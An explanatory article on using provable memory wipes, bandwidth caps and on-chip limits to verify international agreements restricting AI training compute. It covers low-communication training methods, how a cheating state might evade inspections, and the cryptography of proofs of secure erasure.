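# Hardware memory wipes and on-chip usage limits as ways to enforce agreements on AI compute

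## What the agreements would limit, and what an AI server remembers

Memory wipes and on-chip usage limits are two proposed ways to enforce an international agreement on AI computing power, or "compute". A memory wipe overwrites all of a machine's memory and proves to an outside inspector that nothing survived. An on-chip limit is a built-in feature that stops a chip from doing certain kinds of work, or from working at all without permission. AI governance researchers have proposed both for a situation in which several states, some of them rivals, agree to stop training larger AI models but want to keep using the ones they have.

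That second wish makes the problem hard, because companies train models and run them on the same accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200. An inspector who counts the accelerators in a building learns how much work they could do, but not which work they are doing. Measurements from outside may not reveal this either. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that power consumption would probably be a poor guide to what a chip is doing if a well-resourced state was trying to mislead the inspectors.

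### A draft rule

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting AI development well short of systems smarter than humans. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps), about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

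Inspectors can't tell how many operations a data centre has performed by visiting it, so the draft adds a rule about hardware. Any group of connected chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or more memory than 16 H100s have (1,280 GB), would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The MIRI team calculates that they would take 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, assuming low-precision numbers and chips running at half their theoretical speed. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore reach the lower threshold quite easily, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

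The figure of 16 is a compromise. A lower number would leave less room for secret training, but Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than about 100 chips to be hard to find. A few months earlier, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) had set the threshold at eight.

Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would have to continuously verify that the accelerators were not doing prohibited training. Under the draft, the operator must switch the accelerators off if inspectors cannot verify this. Memory wipes and on-chip limits are possible ways to avoid a shutdown. As of October 2026, no binding international limit on AI compute exists, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement is missing.

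### Training and inference

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. When a user sends a request, the accelerators use these weights to calculate an answer, a process called inference. Inference does not change the weights. The machine builds up some working data during a conversation, but it can discard that data afterwards without losing anything the next user needs.

A large training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the model makes predictions on a batch of data, and the software calculates, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. These values are called gradients. The optimizer then adjusts the weights, using the gradients and its own running averages from earlier steps, and the next step starts from the adjusted weights. If the machines lose the weights and the optimizer's averages, the run has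 to go back to its last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights.

Training builds up a large state that becomes more valuable as the run goes on. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes for each weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimizer. Inference needs two bytes or fewer per weight. A model with 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek-R1, would therefore need almost 11 TB for training and about 1.3 TB for inference at two bytes per weight.

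Training also moves far more data than inference. Developers speed up a large run by giving copies of the model to many groups of accelerators, each of which works on different data. The copies must then combine their gradients, and much of that traffic passes between racks, the cabinets of servers whose accelerators are joined by very fast links. Copies that only answer users don't need to exchange data with each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the traffic for DeepSeek-R1. One full set of gradients is about 1.3 TB, and a group of accelerators must both send and receive that much at every step. With a step every ten seconds, the traffic is roughly 260 GB per second. For inference, they assumed a rack of 72 accelerators, each handling 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second at two bytes a token. That produces 1.4 MB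 per second, less than a hundred-thousandth of the training traffic.

They also measured the traffic between two connected machines with two older Nvidia A100s each. Training sent about 1 GB per second and inference about 10 kB per second, again a factor of about 100,000. The test was small and the hardware had slower internal links than a real training cluster, so the close match with the calculation is partly luck, but there is little doubt that training sends far more data than inference. Generating images, which are bigger outputs than text, peaked at around 700 kB per second, still far below training. However, loading a model onto the machines briefly exceeded the 1 MB per second they wanted to allow.

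A difference this large suggests a bandwidth limit, which would cap how much data may enter or leave a rack each second. How high to set the cap is less clear. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, Joshua Clymer divided Google's reported monthly volume of tokens among all its accelerators and got an average of about 20 kB per second into each rack. He suggests a cap of 100 kB per second, a tenth of what Sarbakysh and Moskvin used. The estimates differ mainly because theirs assumes a rack at full load, while his averages over a whole fleet regardless of what each chip was doing.

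Opinions differ on how much a cap would achieve on its own. It would work only as long as training needs heavy traffic between machines, and researchers have already found ways for copies of a model to exchange updates less often. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, one such method cut the data sent between machines from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but they concluded that their limit still worked against it. Clymer is more pessimistic, because much of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, is itself inference and needs little communication. He thinks bandwidth limits would hardly slow training unless inspectors added something stricter.

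One of his candidates is the memory wipe. Forbidden data that gets past the other checks can accumulate on a server until there is enough to be useful. Erasing the server's memory every few minutes would clear this data, provided a cheat could not send it back in faster than the wipes removed it.

### Where a server can hold information

An inspector who wants to erase a server has to know where all its memory is. The memory sizes below are for Nvidia's DGX H100, a widely used server with eight H100 chips. Newer machines generally have more memory. For example, an H200 has 141 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while an H100 has 80 GB.

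| Where | What it holds | Typical size | After a power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | Numbers in use at that instant | About 33 MB per accelerator | Gone |
| Caches | Recently used data, close to the calculating units | About 80 MB per accelerator | Gone |
| HBM | Model weights while the model works | 80 GB per accelerator, 640 GB per server | Gone |
| Ordinary RAM | Data for the server's general-purpose processors | 2 TB | Gone |
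| Solid-state disks | Files, including checkpoints | About 30 TB | Kept |
| Firmware chips | Built-in programs that start each component | Megabytes each | Kept |
| Network switches (outside the server) | Data in transit, plus the switch's own software | Megabytes of buffer and a small disk | Buffer gone, disk kept |

HBM and RAM don't lose their data the instant the power is cut. Both store each bit as an electric charge, which takes seconds to drain away, or minutes if the chip is very cold. A short power cut is therefore weak evidence that they have been erased, and it is no evidence that the disks have been. The disks are also the largest store in the machine, and one server's disks could hold the 11 TB training state from the earlier example more than twice over. Any serious wipe has to include overwriting the disks or having inspectors remove them.

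A machine needs some working software to carry out a wipe, and that software has to be stored somewhere. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey accepts that a small amount of memory may be impossible to wipe in practice, including space used by drivers, firmware and network switches. A few hundred megabytes of this memory could not hold the state of a large training run, but it could preserve something smaller through a wipe.

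Network switches also store data, which is easy to overlook. NVIDIA's manual for its InfiniBand switches, which connect servers at high speed, includes a command that erases the switch's own disk, in part by deleting the encryption keys to the data. This is useful to an owner disposing of old equipment, but a rival state would have to trust that the switch's software had actually erased the disk. A provable wipe is meant to remove the need for that trust.

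### The prover, the verifier and the careful cheat

Proposals in this field usually define two roles. The prover owns and runs the computers and claims to be keeping the agreement, and the verifier checks that claim. A company and its national regulator could fill these roles, but the hardest case is two rival states, where each is the prover for its own computers and the verifier for the other's.

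How good the verifier's checks must be depends on how the prover might cheat. Cryptographers often design for a "malicious" adversary, who will break the rules in any way that works. They also study a "covert" adversary, an idea that *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission against Rational Adversaries* (2020) credits to Aumann and Lindell. According to *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023), a covert adversary can cheat in all the same ways, but the honest side only has to detect cheating with a given probability, because the penalty is assumed to deter it. Scher and colleagues apply the idea to states, describing a competent government that might try to break a verification mechanism but would face major consequences if other states found out.

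With an opponent like this, random checks are worth a great deal more than they first appear to be. *Efficiency Optimizations on Yao's Garbled Circuits and Their Practical Applications* (2017) gives one detection in ten as a rate that could be secure enough. Suppose that cheating once brings a gain *G*, that detection costs the cheat *L*, and that the verifier detects it with probability *p*. Cheating is a bad bet when

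*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

If the chance of detection is one in ten, the loss from being caught has to be more than nine times the gain from cheating to deter a violation. That is hard to achieve if the gain is a decisive lead in AI. But a training run takes weeks or months, and every random check during that time is another chance of discovery. If each check has an independent one-in-ten chance of finding the violation, the chance of getting through 30 of them is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4 percent.

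The calculation assumes that the prover cannot predict the checks and that a check can find the violation. Even a hundred inspections won't help if they examine the wrong disk. Random checks also won't stop a state that no longer cares about being caught and openly leaves the agreement. Scher and colleagues rely on sanctions for that case and, if those fail, on other states disrupting the project.

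### Three families of design, and what each takes on trust

Some designs erase memory from outside, using a proof of secure erasure. The verifier sends the machine enough random numbers to fill its memory and then asks for them back. A machine that can return them all must have stored them, which leaves no room for anything else. samdorey wants this to work without any trust in the machine's hardware, and to take minutes rather than hours. The discussion beneath Clymer's essay describes the same standard as the appropriate one for international agreements.

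The verifier still needs a correct figure for how much memory the machine has, since a disk missing from the inventory would escape the wipe. It also needs an accurate clock and assurance that the machine is not fetching the numbers from another computer. That last need is a reason to combine wipes with a network tap, a device on a cable that records or fingerprints the traffic passing through. Inspectors can bring these things with them or check them on site, and none of them requires trusting the accelerator.

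On-chip limits depend on the chip continuing to enforce a rule while it is in the hands of the party that the rule restrains. In offline licensing, a chip stops or slows down unless it holds a current signed licence. In a fixed set, a chip communicates at high speed only with a small, preset group of other chips. Scher calls help from the chips themselves the gold standard in some sense, since they could report in great detail on what they run, but sees a major security problem because their owners are states with the means to tamper with them. A state that buys its accelerators from a rival also has reason to worry about a built-in limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe challenges for security features built into AI chips.

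Whether a design belongs to this family depends on where the restriction is enforced, and the same restriction can be enforced on the chips or outside them. Clymer's suggestion of replacing the fast cables between racks with slow ones would have a similar effect to a fixed set, but it relies on inspectors watching the cables rather than on the chips.

The remaining designs seal the accelerator in an enclosure with a guarantee processor, a separate trusted chip that checks what the accelerator does and enforces the agreed rules. The enclosure has a tamper response, a protective action it takes when it detects interference, such as erasing secret keys. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, the enclosure destroys the accelerator. They estimate that one form of this could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips.

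Here the accelerator can be an ordinary one, but the two sides have to trust the processor and the box around it. Both would have to examine these for hidden weaknesses before installing them, and the verifier would also have to trust that nobody could open the box unnoticed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* found no consensus among experts on whether hardware-enabled verification between states is feasible. The most optimistic said that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought such verification impossible.

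## The proposal to wipe servers every few minutes

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer proposes frequent memory wipes in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* as one of three measures to make up for the weakness of bandwidth limits. The essay is undated, but it uses figures for late 2025, and Clymer had added an edit by 1 April 2026. He wrote it after about a week of research and calls it unpolished, so its numbers are rough estimates.

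Wiped servers would still need the bandwidth limit. Without that limit, a cheater could copy forbidden data to another machine before each wipe and load it back afterwards.

### Training with little communication

DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which researchers at Google introduced in 2023, lets the copies of a model combine their results much less often than every step. Each copy starts from the same weights and trains alone on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, *H*. It then calculates the change in its weights, called a pseudo-gradient. The copies average their pseudo-gradients, a second optimizer applies the average to the shared weights, and the next round begins. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), this cuts the number of exchanges by roughly a factor of *H* but lowers the quality of the combined update. Clymer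 reads Google's experiments as showing that copies can exchange updates about 2,000 times less often with little harm to the model.

DiLoCo still sends a number for every weight. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called SparseLoCo that sends only the largest changes. It divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values, picks the largest few in each block and rounds each to one of four levels. The machine keeps everything it didn't send in a local error-feedback buffer and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so small changes are eventually sent too.

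The comparison of the methods used eight copies of a model with 512 million weights. The total in the table is the size of one update multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Size of one update | Exchanges | Total | Final loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, every 15 steps | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% of values | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
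| SparseLoCo, sending 0.78% of values | 5.45 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo cut the data by a factor of almost 900 and barely affected the loss, but the results were worse with more copies. When the copies exchanged updates every 50 steps, the best loss SparseLoCo reached was 2.78 with eight copies and 2.88 with 32, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training in both cases. A large data centre has thousands of racks, so it would need either far more copies or copies spread over many racks, which would again require heavy traffic between racks.

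*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest well-documented run of this kind. The run used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200 accelerators, contributed to each round, and they exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each participant sent one value in 64, using two bits for the value and 12 for its position, so each update was about 146 times smaller than one with a 32-bit number for every weight.

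Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing. This is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds they give. The compressed update would be about 2 GB, which would take more than two minutes to upload at 110 megabits per second. The compression ratio is a safer basis for estimates than the timing because it follows from the method.

The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, but it did worse than Llama on some other tests. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought users would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. The run took about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. That is half the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a run and about 50 times the level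 at which it would require approval.

Researchers have kept improving these methods. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact exchange among all copies with an approximate one, so machines spend less time waiting. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) is another recent variant. 0G Labs (2026), a company that sells decentralised computing, claims in a press release to have trained a model with 107 billion weights over 1-gigabit connections, communicating 357 times more efficiently than the standard method. In March 2026 the company had only just begun to repeat the run in public.

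All of these models are much smaller than today's largest. With a limit of 10 MB per second for each rack, sending one byte per weight for a model with a trillion weights would take a little over a day. Covenant-72B's compression would shrink the update to about 27 GB, which would take about 45 minutes to send. If each training step takes ten seconds, the 30 steps between updates take five minutes, so adding 45 minutes of sending would make the run about ten times slower.

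That calculation leaves out the time spent receiving updates. In the Covenant run, every participant downloaded everyone else's updates. With 20 racks, each rack would download about 520 GB a round, which would take more than 14 hours at 10 MB per second, unless another machine combined the updates first. Under the cap of 100 KB per second that Clymer prefers, just sending the compressed update would take about three days.

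A strict bandwidth cap would therefore seriously hinder this kind of training, but only while copies need to exchange updates often. Clymer points to an experiment in which researchers trained parts of a model separately for about 10,000 H100-hours each before merging them. A rack of 100 accelerators would take about four days to train one part, longer than the three days needed to send an update. He concludes that low-communication training could plausibly get around a bandwidth cap even with current algorithms.

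### Why reinforcement learning weakens bandwidth limits

Reinforcement learning worries Clymer more, because a server generating a model's attempts at a task takes in prompts and puts out text, just as it would when answering users. Only the later step of adjusting the weights to make successful attempts more likely needs heavy data traffic, and a much smaller group of machines can do it.

A bandwidth limit works only if training has to send gradients between the inspected machines. Reinforcement learning can avoid this if a state also has undeclared accelerators, which the verifier doesn't know about. Clymer considers a state that hides 5 percent of its accelerators and uses them to adjust the weights, while the declared 95 percent run the model's attempts at tasks. He thinks a hidden share of this size is realistic because intelligence agencies' past estimates of things like tanks and warheads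 had a median error of about 15 percent. However, he expects accelerators to be easier to count than missiles.

Splitting the work so unevenly might slow the cheat's training very little. A model learns almost nothing from most attempts, and Clymer cites several papers that suggest reinforcement learning progresses at a similar rate when developers use only the most informative 5 percent. But he also cites an experiment in which performance had already begun to fall when the developers kept one attempt in 16, or about 6 percent. The share of attempts that developers need to keep probably depends on the task, and the case against bandwidth limits is weaker if that share is not very small.

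The hidden machines would still have to send the latest version of the model to the declared machines, which would have to send back the useful attempts. Wipes make the first transfer harder, because the model is large and would have to be sent again after every wipe.

Clymer uses research that split a model into 32 independent parts, called experts, to estimate how much data a rack would need to receive. If a 100 GB model can be split this way, each part is about 3 GB and fits easily on one rack. At the cap of 100 KB per second, 3 GB takes 30,000 seconds to arrive, or just over eight hours. Developers now refresh the model every few minutes during reinforcement learning, so this would be about 100 times slower than normal. Clymer thinks training could tolerate the delay, in which case the cap alone would not stop it. If inspectors also wiped the rack every few minutes, the 3 GB would never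 finish arriving.

### How much could survive

A simple formula gives the most forbidden data that a rack could ever have to work with. Let *R* be the residual memory, the part that a wipe doesn't reach. Let *B* be the bandwidth limit and *T* the time between wipes. Anything on the rack that came from earlier work must either have stayed in the residual memory or arrived through the connection since the last wipe, so its size *S* satisfies

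*S* ≤ *R* + *BT*.

The approved model doesn't count, because the verifier knows what it contains. With Clymer's cap of 100 KB per second and a wipe every five minutes, *BT* is 30 MB. With a cap of 10 MB per second and a daily wipe, it is 864 GB, which is most of a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight, so daily wipes would achieve almost nothing under that cap. The table gives *BT* for other combinations of cap and wipe interval.

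| Bandwidth limit | Wipe every minute | Every 5 minutes | Every hour | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB per second | 6 MB | 30 MB | 360 MB | 8.6 GB |
| 1 MB per second | 60 MB | 300 MB | 3.6 GB | 86 GB |
| 10 MB per second | 600 MB | 3 GB | 36 GB | 864 GB |

Clymer's 3 GB part would arrive in five minutes at 10 MB per second, so his case for wiping every few minutes depends on a cap near 100 KB per second. With the looser cap, inspectors would have to wipe servers every three seconds to limit transfers between wipes to 30 MB, the amount the tighter cap allows in five minutes.

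Whether the cap can be that low depends on how much traffic inference needs, and Clymer's estimate contains a mistake. He starts from 480 trillion tokens a month at Google and about 3 million H100-equivalent accelerators, with about 100 to a rack. He then states that 12 billion tokens enter each rack every second. At three bytes a token, that would be 36 GB per second, hundreds of thousands of times his cap. The correct figure is 16 billion tokens per rack per month, or about 6,200 per second. At two to four bytes each, that is 12 to 25 KB per second, so his final figure of 20 KB is plausible. But it is an average, and a cap of 100 KB allows only five times as much for busy periods.

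The bound limits what a rack can carry forward, but not what it can compute between wipes. A rack could start with 30 MB of training data and produce a complete set of new weights from it. It would lose those weights at the next wipe, except for any it had sent out or kept in residual memory.

This is a particular problem for low-communication training, which saves bandwidth by keeping a lot of data on each machine. DiLoCo keeps each copy's optimizer averages from one round to the next. SparseLoCo also keeps an error-feedback buffer, which holds changes it has not yet sent. At 16 bytes per weight, a model the size of Covenant-72B has a training state of more than 1 TB. Each round of computing in the Covenant-72B run lasted 20 minutes, so a wipe every five minutes would interrupt each round several times and erase the state each time.

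Compressing the updates wouldn't solve this. The changes from a single round compress well because only a few of them are large. But a wipe returns the rack to the approved model, so it then needs the combined changes from every round since that model. Over many rounds, these affect nearly every weight, which makes them harder to compress.

Frequent wipes also limit how much computing can go into one uninterrupted task. At the speed the MIRI team assumed for its treaty calculations, 100 H100s perform about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations in five minutes, roughly one three-hundredth of the treaty's lower threshold. Clymer worries that developers could keep making progress under a bandwidth limit by training thousands of small models, each on its own rack for a few hours, and sharing only the results. A bandwidth limit would hardly affect these experiments, but a wipe every few minutes would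 cut off any that lasted longer.

If wiping the servers and reloading the approved model took one minute after every five minutes of work, the inspected data centre would lose a sixth of its capacity. Reloading also can't happen under the normal cap of 100 KB per second, since the 1.3 TB of DeepSeek-R1 would take about five months to arrive. Clymer therefore wants a separate fast channel that carries only models on an approved list. The verifier would have to check everything sent through it, because any other data would bypass the limit. Wiping may also be slow, as early tests on real machines took much longer than a minute.

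### How complete a wipe must be

Clymer uses the example of a rack of 100 B100 accelerators, each with 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory. The rack has 19,200 GB in total, so a small model of 1 GB would take up only 0.005 percent of it. He concludes that a wipe has to erase more than 99.99 percent of a rack's memory.

Even 99.99 percent is too lenient for his own example. The remaining 0.01 percent would be 1.9 GB, enough for nearly two of the models he wants to exclude and far more than the 30 MB that could arrive between wipes. A wipe would have to erase about 99.9998 percent of the memory to leave only 30 MB.

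The percentage also depends on what counts as the rack's memory. Clymer's calculation covers only the memory packaged with the accelerators. If the rack used servers like the DGX H100, which also have ordinary RAM and disks, 100 accelerators would come with about 400 TB of storage, and 1 GB would be 0.00025 percent of the total. An agreement would do better to set a limit in bytes, such as 100 MB of residual memory per rack, and to keep disks out of the racks if possible.

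Residual memory also determines how often it makes sense to wipe. Suppose that 300 MB survives every wipe and the cap is 100 KB per second. Wiping every five minutes leaves a bound of 330 MB, and wiping every minute reduces it only to 306 MB. The extra wipes would take up a lot of working time and barely lower the bound, so inspectors would gain more by finding the memory that the wipes miss.

Clymer suggests checking a wipe with a variant of the proof of secure erasure. The accelerators would calculate random-looking data from a number that both sides know, instead of receiving random numbers from the verifier. The verifier would then ask for samples at short notice. If the data takes long enough to calculate, only a machine that has stored it can answer in time.

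Clymer rated wipes "maybe impractical" to implement securely with a year's notice, because the verifier may not know enough about the developer's hardware and because firmware uses memory that is hard to inspect. He thought that disconnecting the fast cables and capping bandwidth could both be ready within that time.

### Two alternatives to wiping

Clymer thinks either of two other measures would work instead of the wipes. One is to account for more than 95 percent of the computing or memory on the declared machines. The verifier would rerun a sample of the declared requests, measure what they need, and compare the total with what the machines can provide. A cheat would then have less than 5 percent of the declared machines' capacity left to use, which adds little to the 5 percent it might already have in hidden data centres. Computing is hard to account for this fully because inference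 rarely keeps all of a server's calculating units busy. Memory may be easier. A commenter on the essay suggested checking that each accelerator's memory holds the approved weights, which could leave too little room for training.

The other alternative is recomputation, in which the verifier reruns a sample of recorded requests on the declared model and checks that the outputs match. This limits the flow of useful attempts out of the declared machines, because another model's attempts would not match. But even honest runs differ slightly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences. Clymer puts the tolerance of current prototypes at about 1 percent of the output, which a cheat could use to get other data out. He wants it below 0.01 percent, so that only one attempt in 10,000 could leave, far fewer than in any reinforcement learning experiment he had seen.

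Recomputation checks only what a server sends out, so the server can still receive almost anything as a prompt. A wipe removes whatever has arrived, so the two measures could work well together. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, lists wipes with recomputation and physical monitoring as additional defences against evasion and leaks. Plan A, a proposal for verifying an AI slowdown, also combines wipes with recomputation.

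Wipes do have the clear advantage for rival states that a developer doesn't have to share its model weights. The verifier only needs a cryptographic fingerprint to recognise the approved weights when they are reloaded after a wipe. Another commenter objected that recomputation would require a developer to share its weights with an adversary. Clymer agreed that this was a big downside and pointed to research on splitting a model so that a small but essential part stays private.

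When Clymer published the essay, he knew of no prototype that met any of his three thresholds. By the later edit, he thought that developing these measures at short notice was feasible and that researchers would probably build prototypes of some of them within a few months. He named recomputation and "proof of memory" as probably workable, but did not include wipes. Proof of memory is the version of his first alternative that measures memory. Like a wipe, it involves showing what a machine's memory contains, but it does so while the machine is serving users, so it doesn't interrupt the work.

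### Where the argument could fail

Clymer's estimates apply to current algorithms. He guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways around any one of his three measures, if they could do it at all. But he thinks "all bets are off" during a period when AI systems are themselves speeding up AI research. A year could still be valuable, because governments could use it to develop more robust security features on the chips. This would replace a method that needs no trust in the chip with one that does.

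The argument for wipes also depends on nobody being able to build a strong model from very small parts. If data arrives at 100 KB per second and wipes are a minute apart, about 6 MB could arrive between wipes. A 100 GB model would need about 20,000 independent parts of 5 MB each. Clymer knows of no work that has come close, and the best example he gives has 32 parts. But he sees no strong argument that it is impossible, and suggests that parts of about 10 MB might work.

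A cheat might not need to bring back a whole part either. Developers often adapt a finished model by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If a useful improvement fitted into 30 MB, the cheat could reload it after every wipe and run it on top of the approved model. How much a model can learn in so little space is an open question, and it matters more for this proposal than the size of the full model. A lower cap or a shorter interval, together with less residual memory, would tighten the bound. Recomputation would also help, since the altered model's outputs would no longer match those of the approved one.

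The last assumption is that undeclared compute stays small. If hidden machines make up 5 percent of the total, they are useful mainly in combination with the declared ones, and wipes can interfere with that. If their share were much larger, a state could train on the hidden machines and leave the declared ones to their permitted work. The hidden machines could also be spread over many sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* examines this kind of training, using a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger runs. In the Covenant run, each participant's eight B200s had about 1,500 GB of high-bandwidth memory. The draft treaty would require a group of chips to be in a declared facility at 1,280 GB, so groups only somewhat smaller than Covenant's could lawfully operate outside declared facilities, where inspectors wouldn't wipe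 them.

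## How a machine can prove that its memory has been erased

A memory wipe does little to reassure a rival state that can't check it. The server's own report is not evidence, because the party being checked controls the software that writes it. A proof of secure erasure avoids this problem by testing what the memory currently holds.

The idea of proving that memory has been erased comes from research on cheap wireless sensors, which are easy to infect with malware and too simple to carry security hardware. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, Perito and Tsudik (2010) wanted to be sure that a sensor was free of malware before they loaded new software onto it. The cheater in their setting is a program that has taken over the device, whereas in an agreement on AI it would be the device's owner, who has many more ways to cheat.

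### Filling the memory with random data

In the simplest version, the device fills its whole memory with random bits from the verifier and then sends them all back.

A correct answer leaves no room for anything else because nobody can compress random data. Suppose the memory holds *n* bits and the device secretly keeps *b* of them for something else. The remaining *n* − *b* bits can be in 2<sup>*n*−*b*</sup> different states, and each state leads to only one answer. But the verifier picked from 2<sup>*n*</sup> equally likely strings, so the device can return the right one with a probability of at most

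2<sup>*n*−*b*</sup> / 2<sup>*n*</sup> = 2<sup>−*b*</sup>.

A device that tried to hide just 100 bits would succeed about once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts, regardless of its speed or the quality of its software. Cryptographers call such a guarantee unconditional because no future computer or mathematical discovery could weaken it.

The drawback is the amount of data to send. Perito and Tsudik needed about 59 seconds to fill a sensor with 644 KB of memory. Filling the 19.2 TB of high-bandwidth memory in Clymer's example rack would take 32 minutes over a 10 GB-per-second link, and reading it back would take another 32 minutes. Under his cap of 100 KB per second, filling the rack's memory would take about six years.

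Instead of sending all the random data back, the device can send a short fingerprint of it. An ordinary hash, which turns data of any length into a short string, is not enough, because the device could calculate it piece by piece as the data arrived, without storing the data. Perito and Tsudik instead use a message authentication code, a fingerprint that also depends on a key, and make the last bits of the random data the key. The device can't start the calculation until the key arrives, so it has to store everything else first. This halves the traffic, but the guarantee now depends on the strength of the authentication code. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) also notes that the security argument for this version is informal.

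Another of their optimisations could matter for AI servers, which have to reload a large model after every wipe. The verifier can fill the memory with an encrypted copy of the new software instead of random data. Without the key, the device can't distinguish the copy from random data or compress it. Once the device has proved that it holds the data, the verifier sends the key and the device decrypts the software in place. If the software is an AI model, one transfer could both wipe the memory and reload the model. However, the prover usually owns the model, so the two sides would need a way to encrypt it with a key that the prover doesn't have.

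### Letting the machine calculate its own filling

*One-Time Computable Self-erasing Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2011) describes a way for the verifier to send much less data. The verifier sends only a short random number, called a seed, and the device uses it to calculate the data that fills its memory.

Ball and Guan (2026) explain in *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* that the scheme is possible only with a time limit. Anyone can calculate the filling from a short seed, so without a limit a cheat could keep the seed, throw away the filling and recalculate whatever the verifier asks for. The filling must therefore be data that a machine can produce from the seed in a long time but not in a short one.

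The calculation therefore needs to have no shortcuts. The usual method is graph labelling. A graph here is a set of numbered nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop, and the nodes with arrows into a node *v* are its parents. The seed determines a hash function *h*, and the device gives each node a label by hashing the node's number together with its parents' labels:

*ℓ*(*v*) = *h*(*v*, *ℓ*(*v*<sub>1</sub>), …, *ℓ*(*v*<sub>*d*</sub>)).

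The device fills its memory with an agreed set of the labels. The verifier then sends memory challenges, each a request for one label picked at random.

The shape of the graph determines how hard it is to cheat. If the nodes have no parents, a cheater can rebuild any missing label with one hash. In a simple chain, where each node has one parent, a cheater who keeps every tenth label can rebuild any other with at most nine hashes and frees nine-tenths of the memory. In a good graph, some missing labels take a lot of computation to rebuild, whichever labels the cheater keeps.

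### The pebbling game

Researchers analyse these graphs with a one-player game. A pebble on a node means the node's label is in memory. The player may put a pebble on a node only if all its parents already have pebbles, and may remove any pebble at any time. Placing a pebble represents calculating one hash, and removing one represents overwriting a label. The number of pebbles on the graph is the memory in use, and the number of placements is the work done. *Cumulative Memory Lower Bounds for Randomized and Quantum Computation* (2023) notes that any way of playing the game gives a way to calculate the labels with the same memory and time. The difficult part of a security proof is showing that no real program can do better than a player of the game.

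In one example, a graph has six nodes, and each node's parents are all the lower-numbered nodes. The device has to store the labels of nodes 4, 5 and 6. An honest device places pebbles on nodes 1 to 6 in order, using six hashes, and then removes the first three pebbles.

Suppose a cheat wants a third of that memory for something else and keeps only two labels, which can be any two of the six. The table gives the number of hashes needed to answer each challenge.

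| Labels kept | Challenge 4 | Challenge 5 | Challenge 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 and 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Whichever two labels the cheat keeps, at least one challenge takes four hashes to answer. Four labels are always missing, and the missing label with the highest number depends on the other three. That label is always one of the three that the verifier can ask for, because the cheat kept only two. If there is time for only three hashes, the cheat will fail at least one of the three possible challenges. The chance of passing 18 challenges in a row is at most (2/3)<sup>18</sup>, which is less than one in a thousand.

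This small graph would be a poor choice for a real device. To place the sixth pebble, the player needs pebbles on the other five nodes, so the calculation takes about twice as much memory as the device ends up filling. Hashing also becomes very slow for large graphs, because each node has so many parents.

Published designs have had similar problems. According to Gil-Pons and colleagues, the method of Dziembowski and colleagues requires work that grows with the square of the memory size. When Gil-Pons and colleagues tested it on microcontrollers, it was one of the fastest methods, taking 1.9 seconds to erase 8 KB on one of them. But a single H100 has 80 GB, ten million times as much memory, so erasing it would take about 10<sup>14</sup> times as much work. A later design by Karvelas and Kiayias is much faster for large memories, but its proof guarantees erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

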